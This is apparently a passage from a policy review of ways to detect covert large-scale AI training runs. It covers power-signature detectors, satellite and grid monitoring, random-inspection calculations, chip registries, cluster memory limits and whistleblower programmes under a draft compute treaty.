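In an experiment with a very small model, hiding the training also took 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after careful tuning. If the increase were similar for large models, which nobody has tested, a run of 10^25 FLOP that would otherwise cost $14 million in rented H100s would cost about $27 million. That might deter a company short of chips, but probably not a government that thought it was racing for superintelligence.

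When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported some, but those rates will hold at a real building only if the inference running there resembles their model of inference, which they have not checked against measurements. The power cycle of real training may also be slower than they assumed. Three training jobs recorded for other research took between 10 and 16 seconds per step, so a practical detector would also have to search lower frequencies, which requires longer recordings.

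An alarm is better treated as a reason to look more closely than as proof that anyone has broken a rule. Some lawful work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, can produce a similar rhythm, and so can a chip's own power management. The detector also doesn't measure the size of a training run, so it could not distinguish permitted fine-tuning from a banned project. It would probably miss sites that do only the inference part of reinforcement learning. To follow up an alarm, inspectors could, for example, watch the operator rerun some of the declared work.

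Sensors nearer the chips pick up more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite a probe on a graphics card's power cables that distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Installing such probes would mean opening the servers, which operators would resist much more than a meter on the supply cable.

### When a facility stops standing out

None of this helps with a building that inspectors do not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the chance of finding such a building falls as the building gets smaller.

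| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building stands out in satellite photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres that found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. That result comes from a single study with few small sites, and Epoch AI's experience suggests the detection limit is nearer 100 MW.

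Electricity records likewise become less useful as facilities get smaller. A steady 10 MW load stands out to a utility, although smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines have similar loads. Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw 1 MW or more. A facility drawing 0.1 MW is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

Even a site with 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's. Smaller sites can also train a model together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that distributed training could exceed existing compute thresholds on hardware kept below the sizes that would require registration, though at extra cost.

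These sizes assume nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not completely rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect the search for hidden hardware to fail before other parts of a treaty do, because inspectors can monitor known chips however small the limit becomes.

### Searching the electricity grid

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful about small sites. The study combines surveys of American buildings, customers' meter records and detailed recordings from two campus networks in California. It examines whether utilities could find a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest the draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households do.

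If the cluster has its own meter, its steady demand day and night makes it stand out. Parshall measures this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A shop that averages 30 kW and peaks at 60 kW has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business. A cluster that averages 26 kW and peaks at 27 kW has a load factor of 0.96. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged over 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 unusual buildings to look into, which would be a lot of work but not impossible.

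Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, cut the theft by more than 80%. Most of the early improvement came from smart meters and analysis of their data. The utility later compared the power entering each local line with the total recorded by the customers' meters on that line. This comparison finds only electricity that nobody pays for, so an AI developer could avoid detection by paying the bill.

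Parshall's method cannot pick out a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger user. For these cases, the study calculates how many random inspections would be needed:

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

Here k is the number of inspections, N the number of possible sites, S the number of sites that contain a cluster, g the desired chance of finding at least one cluster, and d the chance that inspectors find a cluster when they visit its site. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible sites contain a cluster and that inspectors never miss one when they visit. They would have to visit 259 sites for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 100 sites contained clusters, 30 visits would be enough. Secret networks with more clusters are therefore easier to expose, and one discovery may lead inspectors to the rest.

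Parshall estimates how many inspections a year the United States would need for a 95% chance of exposing a secret training run within two years. If inspectors did not know the size of the clusters, they would need about 800 a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP, 6,700 for 10^26 and 40,000 for 10^25. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace safety rules, carries out about 30,000 a year.

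Those estimates are optimistic because they assume that utilities notice every cluster that makes up a large part of a customer's demand, and that every visit to the right site succeeds. In Parshall's test, a simple check for lasting rises in monthly electricity use missed 17 to 26% of clusters, which would roughly double the number of inspections. If half the visits to the right sites also failed, the number would double again, to about 27,000 or more a year for 10^26 FLOP. The estimates also leave out sites that generate their own power.

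Faster meters might narrow the search by detecting the rhythm of training from outside the building. Parshall added power recordings of real training jobs to the campus data and could often detect them at a building's main supply. Higher up the network, other loads sometimes masked the signal. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The tests aimed for one false alarm a day on each line. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, so a national system would produce six million false alarms a month at that rate.

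Power metering relies on the grid's readings, which inspectors could not trust in a country whose government was running the secret project.

### Registries, inspections and whistleblowers

Since meters will miss some hardware, Rahman recommends four other measures and gives a rough rating of how well each would work.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
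| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |

Rahman also rejects capping internet speeds, because it would be an extreme burden on the public, and Barnett's suggestion of monitoring internet traffic, because it would probably catch very little.

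A chip registry records each AI chip's owner, any transfers and its eventual destruction. It works particularly well against distributed training, which takes more hardware than training at a single site. Registering new chips would require only a few countries to cooperate, because very few companies make the most advanced chips and only three make the fast memory they need. Existing chips are harder to register because their owners would have to declare them. Location checks would not help much with these chips, because few have a way to verify their location.

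Registration alone is a modest burden, comparable to registering a car, so Rahman's rating of "low" seems fair. It is less fair for the monitoring and relocation of chips that the draft treaty would add. Thieves and rival governments could also use the register to find valuable hardware, so whoever kept it would have to protect it well.

**Supplier records.** Sales records can fill some of the gaps in a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s and somebody could use them all together, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days, but they probably have many different owners.

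Lawful buyers would hardly notice this kind of tracing, since sellers already keep the records, but they would have to reveal their customers to officials. A seller's records also identify only the first buyer. To follow a chip resold through several countries, investigators would need each country's help.

Rahman, who argued in May 2026 for the draft treaty's 1,280-gigabyte memory limit, estimates that it would force someone evading the rules to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half. More sites would also require more purchases and staff, giving investigators more chances to notice something.

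Rahman says that standard AI servers fall well below the limit. That is true of a server with eight H100 chips, which has 640 gigabytes of memory, but a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips has 2,304. A laboratory that replaced one H100 server with one B300 server would have to register it. Any country could adopt the limit on its own, but a developer could then put its unregistered clusters in a country without the limit.

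**Inspections.** A site visit can settle doubts that meters and records leave open. Within its own borders, a government could send inspectors and get warrants where needed. If they chose sites at random, almost all would be innocent, and the owners would lose time and some privacy. Choosing sites by their electricity use can also cause legal trouble. Sacramento's public utility was taken to court for giving police lists of homes that used unusually large amounts of power, to help them find cannabis growers.

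Inspections between countries are much rarer. Rahman cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. The draft treaty would allow only 20 a year in each country, far fewer than the thousands that Parshall's random searches would take, so international inspectors would need good leads. Beyond those inspections, each country would have to trust its rival to search its own territory honestly.

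**Whistleblowers.** A secret training run needs people to buy, install and repair its chips, and a run spread over hundreds of sites needs many more people than one in a single building. Any of them could report it. The American financial regulator already pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by May 2026, would do the same for people who report violations of chip export controls. Rahman suggests a similar programme for illegal training.

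A reward programme for whistleblowers is probably the best measure to start with. A government can set one up without new technology or another country's agreement, and people who aren't training illegally would hardly notice it, apart from the occasional mistaken report. Baker and colleagues note that its success depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Someone who exposed a project run by their own government might face prison, and a foreign reward programme could do little to protect them. Other countries would then have to rely more on their intelligence agencies, whose evidence is hard for anyone else to check.
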